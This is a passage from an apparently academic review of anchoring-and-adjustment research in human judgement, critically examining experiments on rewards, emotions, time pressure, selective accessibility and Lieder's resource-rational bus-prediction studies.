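Even so, people can earn a reward in more than one way. A participant who wants the money might test more values after 540, as the effort account requires. Or she might recall that Mars takes nearly two Earth years to go round the Sun and jump straight to a figure near 700. Both take effort, but only the first involves further adjustment in small steps. To tell them apart, researchers would have to examine how people reach the more distant answer, for instance by asking them to report each value as they consider it.

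### Anger and disgust

Inbar and Gilovich's finding that angry and disgusted people adjusted more than frightened and sad people is also evidence about effort, though less direct. They concluded that people adjust more vigorously when they feel certain and in control, and connected this with an experiment by Kassam, Koslov and Mendes (2009) on people who had just given a public talk. Speakers whom the experimenters had led to treat the talk as a challenge later adjusted more from self-generated anchors than those who had experienced it as a threat.

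The first experiment did not separate certainty from uncertainty very cleanly. Inbar and Gilovich showed one group a clip from *Cry Freedom* to make them angry and another a clip from *The Shining* to frighten them. On a scale from 0 to 8, the angry group rated their anger at 6.3 and their fear at 3.4, while the frightened group rated their anger at 0.5 and their fear at 4.6. The groups therefore differed far more in anger than in fear, and anger could affect estimates in ways unrelated to certainty. Inbar and Gilovich did not measure how certain anyone felt, and they acknowledge that another mechanism might be responsible.

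The second experiment was partly meant to repeat the finding with different emotions, which makes it less likely that something specific to anger explains the result. Participants watched a clip from *Trainspotting* to induce disgust or *The Champ* to induce sadness, then wrote about how they would feel in the main character's place. The disgusted group adjusted more than the sad group on six of the seven questions, which was a more consistent pattern than in the first experiment. These six included the vodka and Washington questions, on which the angry participants had adjusted less than the frightened ones.

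Both experiments were too small to give much confidence in their results. If the true effect of anger were 0.39 standard deviations, as the first experiment estimated, a study of that size would detect it only slightly more than half the time. In the second experiment, the evidence that emotion matters more for self-generated than for provided anchors depended on excluding one participant's extreme answers. The difference between the two kinds of anchor was significant without those answers (*p* = 0.03) but not with them (*p* = 0.067).

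Inbar and Gilovich also considered whether certainty had helped people remember the right answers. Only 12 of the 824 answers across both experiments were correct, six from the angry and disgusted participants and six from the frightened and sad ones. This rules out a large difference in exact recall, but slightly better approximate knowledge of the answers would also have moved people's estimates.

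More adjustment usually, but not always, brought people closer to the truth. On the explorer question, where the correct answer is 1499, the sad participants' mean answer was 1511 and the disgusted participants' was 1550. If the disgusted participants had been searching more carefully for an accurate answer, their mean should not have been so much further off, although a few extreme guesses could account for much of the gap.

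Larger steps would explain that result better. Inbar and Gilovich mention research in which people overshoot when they add or subtract approximate quantities, and they suggest that certainty might add to the momentum of an adjustment. Someone who moves from 1492 in jumps of 20 years will land further away than someone who uses jumps of 5, even if both stop at the first year that seems plausible. Emotions could then change how far people adjust without changing how much effort they make.

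### What the failures damage

The failed replications most weaken the claim that people adjust too little because they don't try hard enough. The effects of warnings and need for cognition were two of the main pieces of evidence for this claim, and neither has replicated. Distraction has also failed to reduce adjustment from self-generated anchors. The remaining evidence comes mainly from studies of rewards. The alcohol study and the emotion experiments add some support, but their results have other explanations.

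The experiments by Röseler and colleagues also weaken the distinction between self-generated and provided anchors. Epley and Gilovich inferred that the two work through different processes because warnings and rewards affected one and not the other, but in these experiments none of the moderators affected either. Researchers who still want to treat them as separate processes have to rely more on the verbal reports and the head-movement experiments, which have their own problems.

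People's estimates do end up too close to anchors such as 365 days, whatever the reason. Röseler and colleagues found this effect in the same studies in which the moderators failed to change it, so poor questions or careless participants are unlikely to explain those failures.

The stopping rule is also still consistent with the results, although it has lost some support. If people stop at the first value that seems plausible, a general warning may give them no reason to reject that value. The failures would then mean that few people keep adjusting, although the rule allows for those who are able and willing to do so. But a warning could also have no effect if people don't adjust at all, so this result isn't evidence for the rule.

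The failures also don't prove that adjustment is effortless. A warning may not make people think harder, and a distracting task may be too easy to distract them. A decisive test would have to measure people's effort as well as their estimates. If people who were warned considered twice as many values and still gave the same answers, that would be strong evidence against the effort account, but if they considered no more values than anyone else, the experiment would show only that the warning hadn't made them think harder.

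## Adjusting from a number that someone else supplies

Epley and Gilovich thought that people don't adjust from provided anchors mainly because rewards for accuracy had no effect with them. If people do adjust from them, it is wrong to divide anchors into two kinds with different mechanisms, and one theory could cover both self-generated anchors, such as 1776, and provided ones, such as the number on the wheel of fortune. That theory would also have to explain every experiment in which provided anchors did not have the effects it predicts.

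### Not knowing which way to adjust

Simmons and colleagues argued that rewards for accuracy had seemed useless because people often don't know which way to adjust from a provided anchor. In their example, someone who knows nothing about buffaloes estimates how many hairs one has after seeing the number 500,000. She might guess that the true number is higher and say 520,000. If she then learns that an accurate answer will earn her money, she has no particular reason to go up to 600,000, and she may decide that she went the wrong way and move back toward 500,000. If the anchor had been 10 hairs, she would have been sure that the true number was higher, and a reward should have led her to give a higher estimate.

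This defense also changes the theory. Epley and Gilovich's version holds that anyone who thinks harder moves further from the anchor. In the revised version, people who think harder correct whichever mistake they believe they have made, so a reward can lengthen some adjustments and shorten others.

Simmons and colleagues first checked whether people have these doubts. They asked 179 students to estimate the distance from Detroit to Phoenix, with an anchor of 1,200 miles, and the population of Colorado, with an anchor of 10 million. They told one group whether the true value was above or below each anchor. Afterwards, all the students judged whether their estimates were too high or too low. On the distance question, only 27 per cent of students who had not been told the direction thought they had adjusted too little, compared with 51 per cent of those who had. On the population question, the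 figures were 31 and 48 per cent.

The sample wording for the distance question gives the distance between the cities as less than 1,200 miles, but it is nearly 1,700, so some participants may have had good reason to distrust it. A second experiment, with 198 students, avoided this problem by using anchors that were obviously wrong. When the anchor for Miami's average high temperature in August was 10°F, 60 per cent thought they had adjusted too little, compared with 41 per cent when it was 86°F. In the usual anchoring experiment, many people believe they have already adjusted too far, so we should not expect paying them to think again to move their estimates further from the anchor.

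In the main test, some of the 249 students could win $100 for the most accurate answers to ten questions. Some students read a statement that told them which way to adjust, such as "The length of the Mississippi River is greater than 1,200 miles", while others had to decide whether it was greater or less. The prize increased the distance between anchor and estimate when students knew the direction (*p* = 0.03), by roughly 0.4 standard deviations if the groups were about equal in size. It had no significant effect when they did not know the direction (*p* = 0.58).

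Simmons and colleagues also compared high and low anchors for each question, using an index of the anchoring effect:

(mean estimate after the high anchor − mean estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor).

The index is 0 if the anchor has no influence and 1 if estimates differ by as much as the anchors do. If people estimated the Mississippi at 3,000 miles after an anchor of 3,500 and at 1,500 miles after an anchor of 1,200, the index would be 1,500 ÷ 2,300, or 0.65. The index averaged 0.51 when students did not know the direction and 0.32 when they did. Knowing the direction also stops people from adjusting the wrong way, so that drop isn't evidence of extra effort. The effect of the prize on students who knew the direction is better evidence. It reduced their index on all ten questions.

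In two further experiments, participants had to work out for themselves which way to adjust. In one, 127 students answered eight questions without a reward, then revised their answers for a better chance of winning a $50 gift certificate. Some anchors were plausible and others absurd. For the year the television comedy *Seinfeld* first aired (1989), for example, 1995 was a plausible anchor and 2005 an absurd one. When the students revised their answers, they moved 0.26 standard deviations further from the absurd anchors and 0.07 back toward the plausible ones. The other experiment, with 57 students, compared separate paid and unpaid groups and found the same pattern. Its separate results for absurd and plausible anchors were weak, though, with one-tailed *p*-values of just under 0.04 and 0.06.

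### Bobcats and body temperature

If knowing the direction is what matters, rewards should not make people adjust further from self-generated anchors when they don't know which way to adjust. Simmons and colleagues tested this by asking people to estimate either the highest body temperature ever recorded in a human or the average body temperature of a bobcat. Both questions make people think of normal human temperature, 98.6°F, but people know which way to adjust only for the first. After excluding people who had looked up the answer, didn't know the anchor or hadn't used it, they had 225 participants.

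As in the *Seinfeld* experiment, participants answered once without a reward and then revised their answers for a chance to win a gift card. Both groups had the same familiar number as an anchor, but those estimating the highest human temperature moved 0.24 standard deviations further from it, while those estimating the bobcat's temperature moved 0.21 standard deviations back toward it.

Epley and Gilovich could reply that 98.6°F is not a self-generated anchor in the bobcat question, because they define such anchors as values that the judge knows to be wrong, and most people don't know whether a bobcat's body temperature differs from a human's. But they would then be conceding most of the argument. If an anchor counts as self-generated only when people know that it is wrong and which way to adjust, what they know matters much more than who came up with the number.

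This reading is supported by a survey in which 105 people rated, from 1 to 7, how certain they were of which direction to adjust on Epley and Gilovich's questions. The average was 5.60 for self-generated anchors and 4.56 for provided ones, but the two sets overlapped. People were more certain that Chicago has over 200,000 inhabitants (6.11), where the anchor was provided, than that Washington was elected after independence (5.20), where it was self-generated. Earlier comparisons of the two kinds of anchor therefore also compared questions on which people knew the direction with questions on which they often did not.

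These experiments are strong evidence that people sometimes adjust from provided anchors, but weaker evidence about how people reach their first answer. In the *Seinfeld* and bobcat experiments, the reward changed an estimate that participants had already given. That first estimate could have come from facts that the anchor brought to mind. Simmons and colleagues accept this possibility and conclude that both mechanisms contribute. They also mention an unpublished study in which estimates from provided anchors fell in the half of the plausible range nearest the anchor, especially when people were certain which direction to adjust. This result would extend the main evidence for the stopping rule to provided anchors, but it deserves little weight until the study is published in full.

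### Limiting the time for adjustment

If a reward makes people adjust for longer, a time limit should make them stop sooner. Röseler and colleagues based their 2025 test on this prediction. In their formula, with its *n* moves of size *s* and pauses of *p* seconds, a limit of *T* seconds interrupts the adjustment only if *T* is shorter than *n* × *p*. It then reduces the adjustment by

*s* × (*n* − ⌊*T*/*p*⌋).

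The woman estimating her drive to the airport needed 6 seconds to make her three adjustments. With a limit of 3 seconds, she would have time for only one and would answer 45 minutes instead of 55. A limit of 7 seconds would change nothing. The 3-second limit would also change nothing if hurrying cut her pauses to 1 second. An experiment that finds no effect of time could mean that people don't adjust in this way, that they had enough time, or that they adjusted faster.

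Earlier results were mixed. Time pressure made no difference when consumers judged prices, but Lieder and colleagues found that people predicting when a bus would leave relied more on anchors when time was costly. In *Anchoring-and-Adjustment During Affect Inferences*, Yik and colleagues (2019) found a stronger anchoring effect under time pressure when people judged the feelings of characters in stories, though only with high anchors. Yik and colleagues supplied numbers as anchors, which makes their experiment more directly comparable with the later ones, although Röseler and colleagues describe those anchors as self-generated in one place and as non-numerical in another. None of the earlier studies was preregistered, whereas Röseler and colleagues published their plans for all four of theirs in advance.

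In the river study, 180 people estimated the lengths of 30 rivers after reading hints that the true length was above or below a certain number. One group had two minutes for the whole task, and the other had no time limit. The analysis used only the first six rivers. The anchoring effect was very large, with estimates averaging 1,567 km longer after high anchors than after low ones, although the rivers were equally long on average. The time limit increased this gap by only 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.38.

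The planned check on whether people felt hurried failed. Röseler and colleagues had intended to average the answers to three questions, or to use only the statement "I hurried up" if the answers were too inconsistent. The answers were too inconsistent, and the two groups agreed with that statement about equally. But the group with the time limit scored 1.53 standard deviations higher on the statement "I felt time pressure", which is a very large difference. The check therefore seems to have failed partly because "I hurried up" happened to come first.

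A more serious problem is that the time limit probably did little to change how long people spent on each river. Most of the people with a time limit completed only 12 to 17 rivers in about two minutes, or roughly 7 to 10 seconds per river. Almost everyone in the other group completed all 30, in a median time of 266 seconds, or about 9 seconds per river. If the pressured group had as long to adjust on the first six rivers as everyone else, the formula predicts no difference between the groups.

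### Estimates that went too far

The city-distance study set a separate time limit of 4, 10, 16 or 22 seconds for each question. The 290 participants estimated flight distances between European cities by clicking on a line that ran from 0 to 1,300 km. The anchors were 40 per cent above or below the true distance. Relative adjustment was about the same with 4 seconds as with 22 (a difference of 0.045 standard deviations). But it averaged 129 per cent, so people on average went past the correct answer. Raising an anchor by 100 km lowered the estimates by about 56 km, the reverse of the usual anchoring effect.

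The table shows a pattern that is not visible in the average. It gives mean estimates and relative adjustments for each distance, calculated from the published means for the four time limits.

| True distance (km) | Low anchor | Mean estimate | Relative adjustment | High anchor | Mean estimate | Relative adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 411 | 247 | 626 | 231% | 575 | 442 | 81% |
| 503 | 302 | 657 | 176% | 704 | 488 | 108% |
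| 556 | 334 | 692 | 161% | 778 | 565 | 96% |
| 647 | 388 | 766 | 146% | 906 | 674 | 89% |
| 753 | 452 | 749 | 99% | 1,054 | 583 | 156% |
| 864 | 518 | 840 | 93% | 1,210 | 830 | 110% |

People overshot mainly from the low anchors for the shorter distances, and only from the high anchors for the two longest. In each case, they moved further when the anchor left more room on the line. From 247 km they could go up by 1,053 km, while from 575 km they could go down by only 575 km.

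The hints and the fixed ends of the line could explain this. Someone who knows only that the distance is more than 247 km and that the line ends at 1,300 might click near the middle of the remaining range, at about 773. Someone who knows only that it is less than 575 km might click near 288. Some knowledge of geography would bring both answers closer to 411, but the first could easily stay above the second. The low anchor would then produce the higher estimate even if people had no special tendency to avoid anchors.

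Other experiments have found that people's willingness to adjust depends on how far they can adjust. In *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, participants were less likely to adjust by at least 6 units when the maximum adjustment was 6 than when it was 15. An adjustment of 379 km may have felt modest on a line with 1,053 km available, even though it was more than twice the adjustment needed.

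Röseler and colleagues suggest instead that marking the anchor on a visible scale may have pushed estimates away from it. In two experiments with 200 adults, Spicer and colleagues (2022) found that earlier comparisons can both attract and repel later judgements (*Perceptual and Cognitive Judgments Show Both Anchoring and Repulsion*). Röseler and colleagues summarise that work as showing that nearby values repel and distant ones attract. Repulsion may have contributed to the overshooting, but it doesn't by itself explain why people overshot most on the side with more room. Röseler and colleagues varied the response scale in an unpublished follow-up, but the results were inconclusive.

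Whatever the cause, participants showed no anchoring effect, so this study is a poor test of whether time pressure increases it. Participants also had to wait until the last two seconds to click under every time limit, so even those with 22 seconds may have felt rushed when they answered.

### Letters, redwoods and house cats

The third study, with 60 people instead of the planned 100, used a new task. Participants saw a grid of the letters *b* and *d* for two seconds, then chose between the correct count of the *b*s and a count closer to the anchor. They had either one second to choose or as long as they liked. The anchor did not significantly increase the number of wrong choices with or without the time limit, so again there was no anchoring effect for time pressure to change. The results leaned slightly in the predicted direction, but the interaction between anchor and time pressure was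 not significant (*p* = 0.10).

The fourth study, the most informative, returned to ordinary anchoring questions. Its 368 participants estimated the height of the tallest redwood tree, the number of United Nations members and the top speed of a house cat. Each question came with an example answer, supposedly from another participant, which served as the anchor. People with a time limit answered in 4.2 seconds on average, and the others in 9.9 seconds. The anchoring effect was large in both groups, and time pressure did not significantly change it (*p* = 0.47).

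Even this result does not rule out the adjustment account. The example answer stayed on the screen for 5 seconds before the 7-second limit began, so people may have finished adjusting before the clock started. Röseler and colleagues also excluded 52 people who missed the limit on at least one question, although the limit was most likely to have interrupted those people's thinking. Unlike in the other three studies, nobody told participants which way to adjust. In Simmons and colleagues' survey, people rated their certainty about the direction at only 3.8 out of 7 for the high United Nations anchor and 4.2 for the low house-cat anchor. Some participants with more time may therefore have used it to move back toward the anchor.

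Pooling the four studies gave a correlation of 0.02 between time pressure and the size of the anchoring effect, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.086. The upper end corresponds to a difference of about 0.17 standard deviations, which seems to exclude all but a small effect. However, the precision of the pooled estimate overstates how well the studies tested the prediction, because two of them contributed no ordinary anchoring effect and the time limit in the river study may not have made people answer any faster.

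### Whether to discard the model

Röseler and colleagues nevertheless want to discard the current model, because time pressure did not significantly change the anchoring effect in any of the four studies. They acknowledge that its supporters could still say that even a one-second limit was too generous, because the model doesn't specify how long each step takes. Röseler and colleagues tried to address this objection by using limits from one second to two minutes and several kinds of question. They also point out that people can describe their adjustments, which would be surprising if the whole process took a tiny fraction of a second. In one study of price negotiations, participants who had to record every step moved steadily in one direction, by smaller and smaller amounts.

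They still think models of adjustment are the most promising in anchoring research, provided that the models let people move back toward the anchor as well as away from it. Someone might go from 40 minutes to 60, decide that is too long and return to 55. More time would then allow more steps, but the final answer would not necessarily be farther from the anchor. Distraction and the enjoyment of thinking might also affect the number of steps without changing the final distance, which could explain why neither changed the anchoring effect in the replications by Röseler, Bögler and colleagues.

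The proposal fits Simmons and colleagues' finding that rewards can bring estimates back toward an anchor. But a model in which people may move either toward or away from the anchor is even harder to refute unless it predicts when they will turn back. Simmons and colleagues predicted that people turn back when they are unsure whether the answer is above or below the anchor, and several experiments supported this. Their prediction can't explain why time had no effect in the river study, where hints told everyone which direction was correct.

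The negative results also don't test the original claim about self-generated anchors. All four studies used provided anchors, and Epley and Gilovich had said that people don't adjust from those, so they could regard every result as confirmation. Röseler and colleagues count the results against adjustment in general because they think researchers have dropped the distinction between the two kinds of anchor, partly because of work by Simmons and colleagues. Their broader conclusion therefore depends on whether the two kinds should be treated alike. An experiment with the Mars or vodka questions and a strict limit on each answer would test the original claim directly.

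Nobody earned a reward for accuracy in these studies either. Under the stopping rule, people with no reason to look for a better answer may finish within a second or two, so the time limit may have cut few of them short. Combining a reward with a time limit would show whether the limit removes the extra adjustment that Simmons and colleagues found.

### Failed tests of selective accessibility

Direct tests have failed to find the selective recall on which the theory of selective accessibility depends. Both Epley and Gilovich and their critics had long assumed that this theory explained the effect of anchors that someone else supplies, so the weak evidence for adjustment now matters more.

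In *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) ran four experiments using a procedure they regarded as a signature test of the theory, and a fifth using a different method. They found no evidence for selective accessibility in any of them. FORRT's atlas lists the work as a failed replication of Mussweiler and Strack's *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks* (2000).

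Harris and colleagues also concluded that the reasoning behind some of the earlier tests was shaky and advised researchers to stop using them. The failures are therefore less damaging to the theory than they first appear, because a negative result is weak evidence if the test can't reveal whether anchors bring one-sided facts to mind. For the same reason, positive results from those tests gave the theory little support.

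A simpler test is to ask people what comes to mind. In Bahník's *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value* (2021), participants compared a category with an anchor and then gave an example from the category. If selective accessibility is right, someone asked whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks should be more likely to name a Mercedes than someone asked about 20,000. Bahník found no such bias toward the anchor. But people whose examples had higher values did give higher estimates, so they apparently used what came to mind, even though the anchor did not determine it.

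This undermines the link that distinguishes selective accessibility from other theories. It may not rule out the theory, because a single example is a crude measure of what someone is thinking. A person may recall several expensive cars and still name a Volkswagen because it is the most typical German car.

Bahník had earlier found support for the theory with Strack, one of its creators. In *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* (2016), they predicted that an anchor would have no influence if the final question would bring the same facts to mind anyway. Their results agreed with this prediction, which does not obviously follow from the adjustment account.

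*Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Mandel and Rinott, 2025) reports eight experiments, with 3,299 participants, that used anchors to change beliefs, such as how much the average household gives to charity each year. The anchors affected the targeted belief without similarly affecting other beliefs, and the effect was still present several days later. The researchers interpret both findings as support for selective accessibility.

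The findings count against the idea that an anchor only briefly changes how people use a scale of numbers, but they are much less helpful for distinguishing selective accessibility from adjustment. Someone who starts at a high number and adjusts too little may remember her own estimate and repeat it the following week. Adjusting an estimate of charitable giving also wouldn't change her beliefs about an unrelated subject. Röseler and colleagues go too far in calling selective accessibility falsified, but its supporters still need to show reliably that anchors make people recall one-sided facts.

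### Eye movements and the case for both

In *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tracked people's eyes to try to observe the two processes. They assumed that the effort of adjusting would enlarge the pupils and reduce blinking, while selective accessibility would make people search a picture or text faster and spend less time on the relevant parts.

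In their first experiment, Yu and colleagues had 97 people answer general-knowledge questions, estimate product prices and judge quantities in pictures, either with or without an anchor. People with an anchor moved their eyes more often and spent less time looking at the relevant information about products and pictures. The researchers attribute this to selective accessibility. But these people had already answered a comparison question about the same product or picture, so they may have searched faster because they knew where to look.

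The signs of effort were weak. Anchors reduced blinking only in the product-price task, where they also enlarged the pupils slightly (*p* = 0.086). They had no significant effect on pupil size in the other two tasks or on how demanding people said any of the tasks were.

The second experiment, with 31 people, varied how far the anchor lay from the correct answer on general-knowledge questions. More distant anchors produced larger gaps between anchor and estimate, which Yu and colleagues treat as larger adjustments. But people who ignored the anchor would produce the same result, because an estimate that doesn't change with the anchor is further from a distant anchor than from a close one. Each participant also answered the same questions with several anchors and may have remembered their earlier estimates.

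The response times are harder to dismiss. People took longer to answer when the anchor was further away, and their pupils were larger (*p* = 0.026), as expected if they were working through more values. But an absurd number could also have surprised them into thinking longer, without any step-by-step adjustment. If people do spend the extra time adjusting, then under a strict time limit their estimates should cover a smaller share of the distance needed when the anchor is further away. Röseler and colleagues did not test this, because in their river and city studies all the anchors in a given direction were the same proportion away from the truth.

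## Predicting when a bus will leave

Lieder's model, in which people stop adjusting once another step would take more time than the added accuracy is worth, goes back to a proposal by Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012) in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*. They argued that each step removes less error than the last but takes just as long, so accepting some bias in order to answer quickly need not be a mistake. Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and Goodman (2018) tested the proposal in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*. They asked people to predict when a commuter's bus would leave, and deducted points for errors, time taken, both or neither.

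### How many steps to take

The proposal treats estimation as sampling, in which a person moves among possible answers and visits the more probable ones more often. It uses the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard computing method for exploring uncertain quantities. In this model, a person starts at the anchor and considers a random change that is as likely to raise the estimate as to lower it. If the new value seems more probable than the current one, she moves to it. If it seems less probable, she moves with a probability equal to the new value's probability divided by the current one's. She repeats this for a set number of steps and reports the value she has reached.

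Suppose she thinks a bus is twice as likely to be 16 minutes late as 12 minutes late. She always accepts a move from 12 to 16, but accepts a move from 16 to 12 only half the time. If she carried on long enough, the share of her time at each value would match its probability, and her starting point would no longer matter. Statisticians usually discard the values from the early period, called burn-in, because the starting point still influences them. Lieder and colleagues suggested that people answer during burn-in.

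On average, the gap between her estimate and the value her knowledge favours shrinks by about the same proportion at every step. If *a* is the anchor, *x* is the value she would eventually settle around, and *r* is the share of the gap that survives each step, then Lieder approximates her average estimate after *t* steps as

*a* × *r*ᵗ + *x* × (1 − *r*ᵗ).

With an anchor of 7.5 minutes, a favoured value of 20 and an *r* of 0.8, the gap starts at 12.5 minutes and falls to 10, 8, 6.4 and 5.1. The first four steps therefore reduce the error by 2.5, 2, 1.6 and 1.3 minutes. If a step is worthwhile only when it reduces the error by more than 1.5 minutes, she stops after the third. Her average estimate is then 13.6 minutes, 49 per cent of the way from the anchor to the favoured value. This calculation ignores the random scatter of individual estimates. In the 2012 simulations, the best number of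 steps was about ten or fewer over a wide range of penalties per step, whereas statisticians often run the same algorithm for thousands of steps.

The prediction about distance depends on when people choose the number of steps. If they choose it afresh for each problem, someone who starts 25 minutes from the correct answer should take six steps and end 6.6 minutes away, almost the same as the 6.4 minutes left after starting 12.5 minutes away. In the later version, people settle on a number that works well on average across many problems. Someone who always took three steps would start 25 minutes away and end 12.8 minutes away. The bus experiments rely on this second version, in which the bias grows in proportion to the distance.

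Lieder and colleagues first checked the model against Study 1b of *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, in which 54 people estimated six quantities and a separate group gave plausible ranges for them. With only one adjustable number, the model predicted where estimates would fall within those ranges, and its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the results. That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because there were only six questions and the researchers had already given the model the anchors, the ranges and the correct answers. They also assumed that people typically consider changes of about 10 units, whether the units are days, years or degrees Fahrenheit, so asking for the freezing point of vodka in Celsius would have changed the prediction even though it would hardly change how people think.

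### The task and the scoring rule

People who misjudge the orbit of Mars may have adjusted too little, or they may be misinformed. The bus task largely avoids this ambiguity because participants learned what they needed to know during the experiment. For Experiment 1, Lieder and colleagues recruited 30 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and excluded six who had misunderstood the timeline or the costs.

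One story concerned Jacob, who commutes on the number 22 bus. On average one bus leaves at 8:01 and the next at 8:21, but the times vary, and on some days he misses the first. Participants saw when the bus had come on ten earlier workdays and made five practice predictions. They then made 20 more that counted. Each time, a timeline showed the timetable and the moment Jacob reached the stop, and participants clicked on the time at which they thought he would get on. They then saw the actual departure time and their score, which was

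100 − (error cost × size of error) − (time cost × seconds taken),

or zero if that came out negative. The error cost was either 0 or 10 points per unit on the timeline, presumably a minute, and the time cost was either 0 or 30 points per second. Each participant worked through all four combinations in random order, with a different commuter and bus route each time.

When participants lost points for both error and time, a prediction that was off by 3 minutes and took 2 seconds earned 10 points. An extra second of thought was worthwhile only if it was likely to reduce the error by more than 3 minutes. There was no deadline, so participants could decide how long to think. The money was trivial, since 100 points were worth one cent.

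### Measuring adjustment by a slope

The researchers couldn't see where anyone started. They inferred it from the way predictions rose with the true delay, by fitting the line

X̂ = α + βx,

where X̂ is the predicted delay and x is the true one. If people start from an anchor *a* and cover a share β of the distance to the truth, their prediction is *a* + β(x − *a*). The two expressions match when

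*a* = α/(1 − β),

so the slope β gives the relative adjustment and the line as a whole gives the anchor. In Experiment 1, the anchor came out at about 7.5 minutes and the relative adjustment at 0.413. For a true delay of 20 minutes, the average prediction should therefore be 7.5 + 0.413 × 12.5, or about 12.7 minutes, which is more than 7 minutes too early. For a true delay of 2 minutes it should be 5.2, which is too late. Participants did overestimate delays of less than 3 minutes and underestimate those of more than 7.

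Both costs changed the slope as the proposal predicts. Charging for time cut the relative adjustment from 50.7 to 31.0 per cent, and charging for errors raised it from 31.6 to 50.1 per cent. The table shows all four combinations of the two costs for this experiment and for Experiment 2, in which participants considered a provided anchor before each prediction.

| Costs that applied | Relative adjustment, Experiment 1 | Relative adjustment, Experiment 2 |
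|---|---|---|
| Neither | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Error only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Both | 42.5% | 32.0% |

In two of these conditions, participants had no financial reason to predict anything. When neither cost applied, every answer earned 100 points, and when only time cost points, the best strategy was to click anywhere at once. The effect of the error cost therefore comes from comparing people who were paid to be accurate with people who were not, some of whom may hardly have tried. The effect of the time cost is more informative when errors also cost points. In that case, it reduced the relative adjustment in Experiment 1 from 57.8 to 42.5 per cent.

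### Guessing near the average

A slope below one doesn't prove that anyone adjusted. Departure times were partly random, so even the best possible forecaster would have predicted too late a time when the bus happened to leave early, and too early a time when it happened to leave late.

Imagine a commuter who sometimes reaches the stop early and sometimes late. On early days his bus leaves 0 or 10 minutes after the scheduled time, with equal chances, and on late days it leaves 10 or 20 minutes after. The best guesses are 5 minutes on early days and 15 on late ones. A forecaster who always makes these guesses says 5 when the true delay is 0 and 15 when it is 20. When it is 10, she says 5 half the time and 15 the other half, or 10 on average. The line through her predictions is

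X̂ = 5 + 0.5x.

The formula gives her an anchor of 5/(1 − 0.5), or 10 minutes, and a relative adjustment of 50 per cent, although she never thought of 10 minutes or adjusted anything. In general, an ideal forecaster's slope equals the share of the variation in departures that arrival times can predict, and her supposed anchor is the average delay.

The objection also leads to another explanation for the effects of cost. Someone in a hurry might ignore the arrival time on some trials and click near the usual departure time. If the slope is 0.507 when people use the arrival time on every trial, it falls to 0.31 when they ignore it on about 39 per cent of trials. They would still be sensibly trading accuracy for speed, but they would not be adjusting from an anchor.

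Lieder and colleagues knew that the answers to Experiment 1 might only look like adjustments. On alternate trials they had made the commuter arrive early and the bus run on time, so that people would have a low number in mind for the next prediction. When they assumed instead that people started from their own previous prediction, they reached the same conclusions about the costs. The result therefore depends less on one assumption about the anchor, but for the same reason the pattern doesn't show where people started, or whether they used a starting point at all.

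The researchers could have avoided much of the problem by comparing each prediction with the best guess available from the arrival time. They could calculate that guess because they had chosen the delay distributions. The forecaster in the example would then have a slope of exactly one, and a lower slope would mean that people had failed to use what they knew. This comparison would also fit the theory better, because in the model people move toward the value best supported by what they know, and they can't know how a random delay will turn out.

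### Asking about an earlier or a later bus

Experiment 2 tested whether a provided anchor would shift the predictions. Of the 60 people recruited, 43 remained after exclusions. Before each prediction, they said whether the commuter would leave before or after a time 3 minutes past the scheduled departure of either the first bus or the second (8:04 or 8:24 for Jacob). Participants earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 100 for a wrong one. They answered correctly about three-quarters of the time.

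The average prediction was 10.0 minutes when people saw the low anchor and 12.1 when they saw the high one. Of the results from the two experiments, this is the most useful for answering the objection. The provided times influenced the answers, and a habit of guessing near the average can't explain the difference, because each person saw both anchors equally often in a shuffled order.

The influence was small, though. In Jacob's case the anchors were 20 minutes apart, but predictions moved by only 2 minutes, a tenth of that distance. In Simmons and colleagues' experiment, the students' answers moved by roughly a third to a half of the distance between anchors. The bus participants had seen ten real departures and received feedback after every trial, so they had good reason to give the provided times little weight.

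The regression, by contrast, estimates the anchors at 9.7 and 12.7 minutes, although the researchers had supplied 3 and, in Jacob's case, 23. It estimates the relative adjustments at only 30 and 27 per cent. Someone who started at 3 minutes and adjusted 30 per cent of the way to a true delay of 10.5 would answer about 5, and someone who started at 23 and adjusted 27 per cent of the way would answer nearly 20. The actual averages were much closer together.

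The calculation uses 10.5 because the published figures imply that the true delays averaged between 10 and 11 minutes, since a fitted line of this kind passes through the point where the true delay and the prediction are both average. The inferred anchors therefore lie close to the average delay, as they would if people mostly guessed near it, a little above or below depending on the anchor they had just considered.

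As in Experiment 1, the slope fell when time was penalised, from 37.2 to 28.2 per cent, and rose when errors were penalised. The size of the second effect is unclear because the article's text gives an increase from 31.2 to 34.2 per cent, while the four conditions in the table above imply an increase from 27.3 to 38.2. The published analysis of variance is consistent with the larger increase.

These changes in slope are open to the same objection. A better test would be whether the 2-minute difference between high and low anchors widened when people were penalized for taking longer. Ignoring the arrival time would not by itself widen it. Lieder and colleagues did not report this comparison. Röseler and colleagues measured whether time limits changed how strongly an anchor influenced answers, and found no effect.

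The slopes were also lower in Experiment 2 than in Experiment 1. Lieder and colleagues suggest that people may take a provided anchor as a hint that the answer is nearby. But the second experiment also used a different set of arrival times. If those times predicted departures less well, the slopes would have been lower even for someone who ignored every anchor.

### Two reasons to stop

A person who follows the sampling model may stop adjusting before she reaches her plausible range or continue until she is well inside it. The clearest difference from the plausible-value stopping rule is that only the sampling model predicts a clearly larger bias from a more distant anchor. In the bus task, the bias grew linearly as the true delay moved away from the inferred anchor. But guesses near the average produce the same linear pattern, so this result can't show that the sampling model is right.

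Lieder objects on theoretical grounds to the idea that people stop adjusting once a value seems plausible. If people stop when a value's probability passes a fixed threshold, no single threshold suits every question. When someone is very unsure, she gives many values a low probability each, and none may ever pass. A threshold low enough for that case would make her accept poor answers to questions she knows more about. This is a good argument against a fixed threshold, but a weaker one against a plausible range, because a range consists of whatever values the person would accept and so widens when she knows less.

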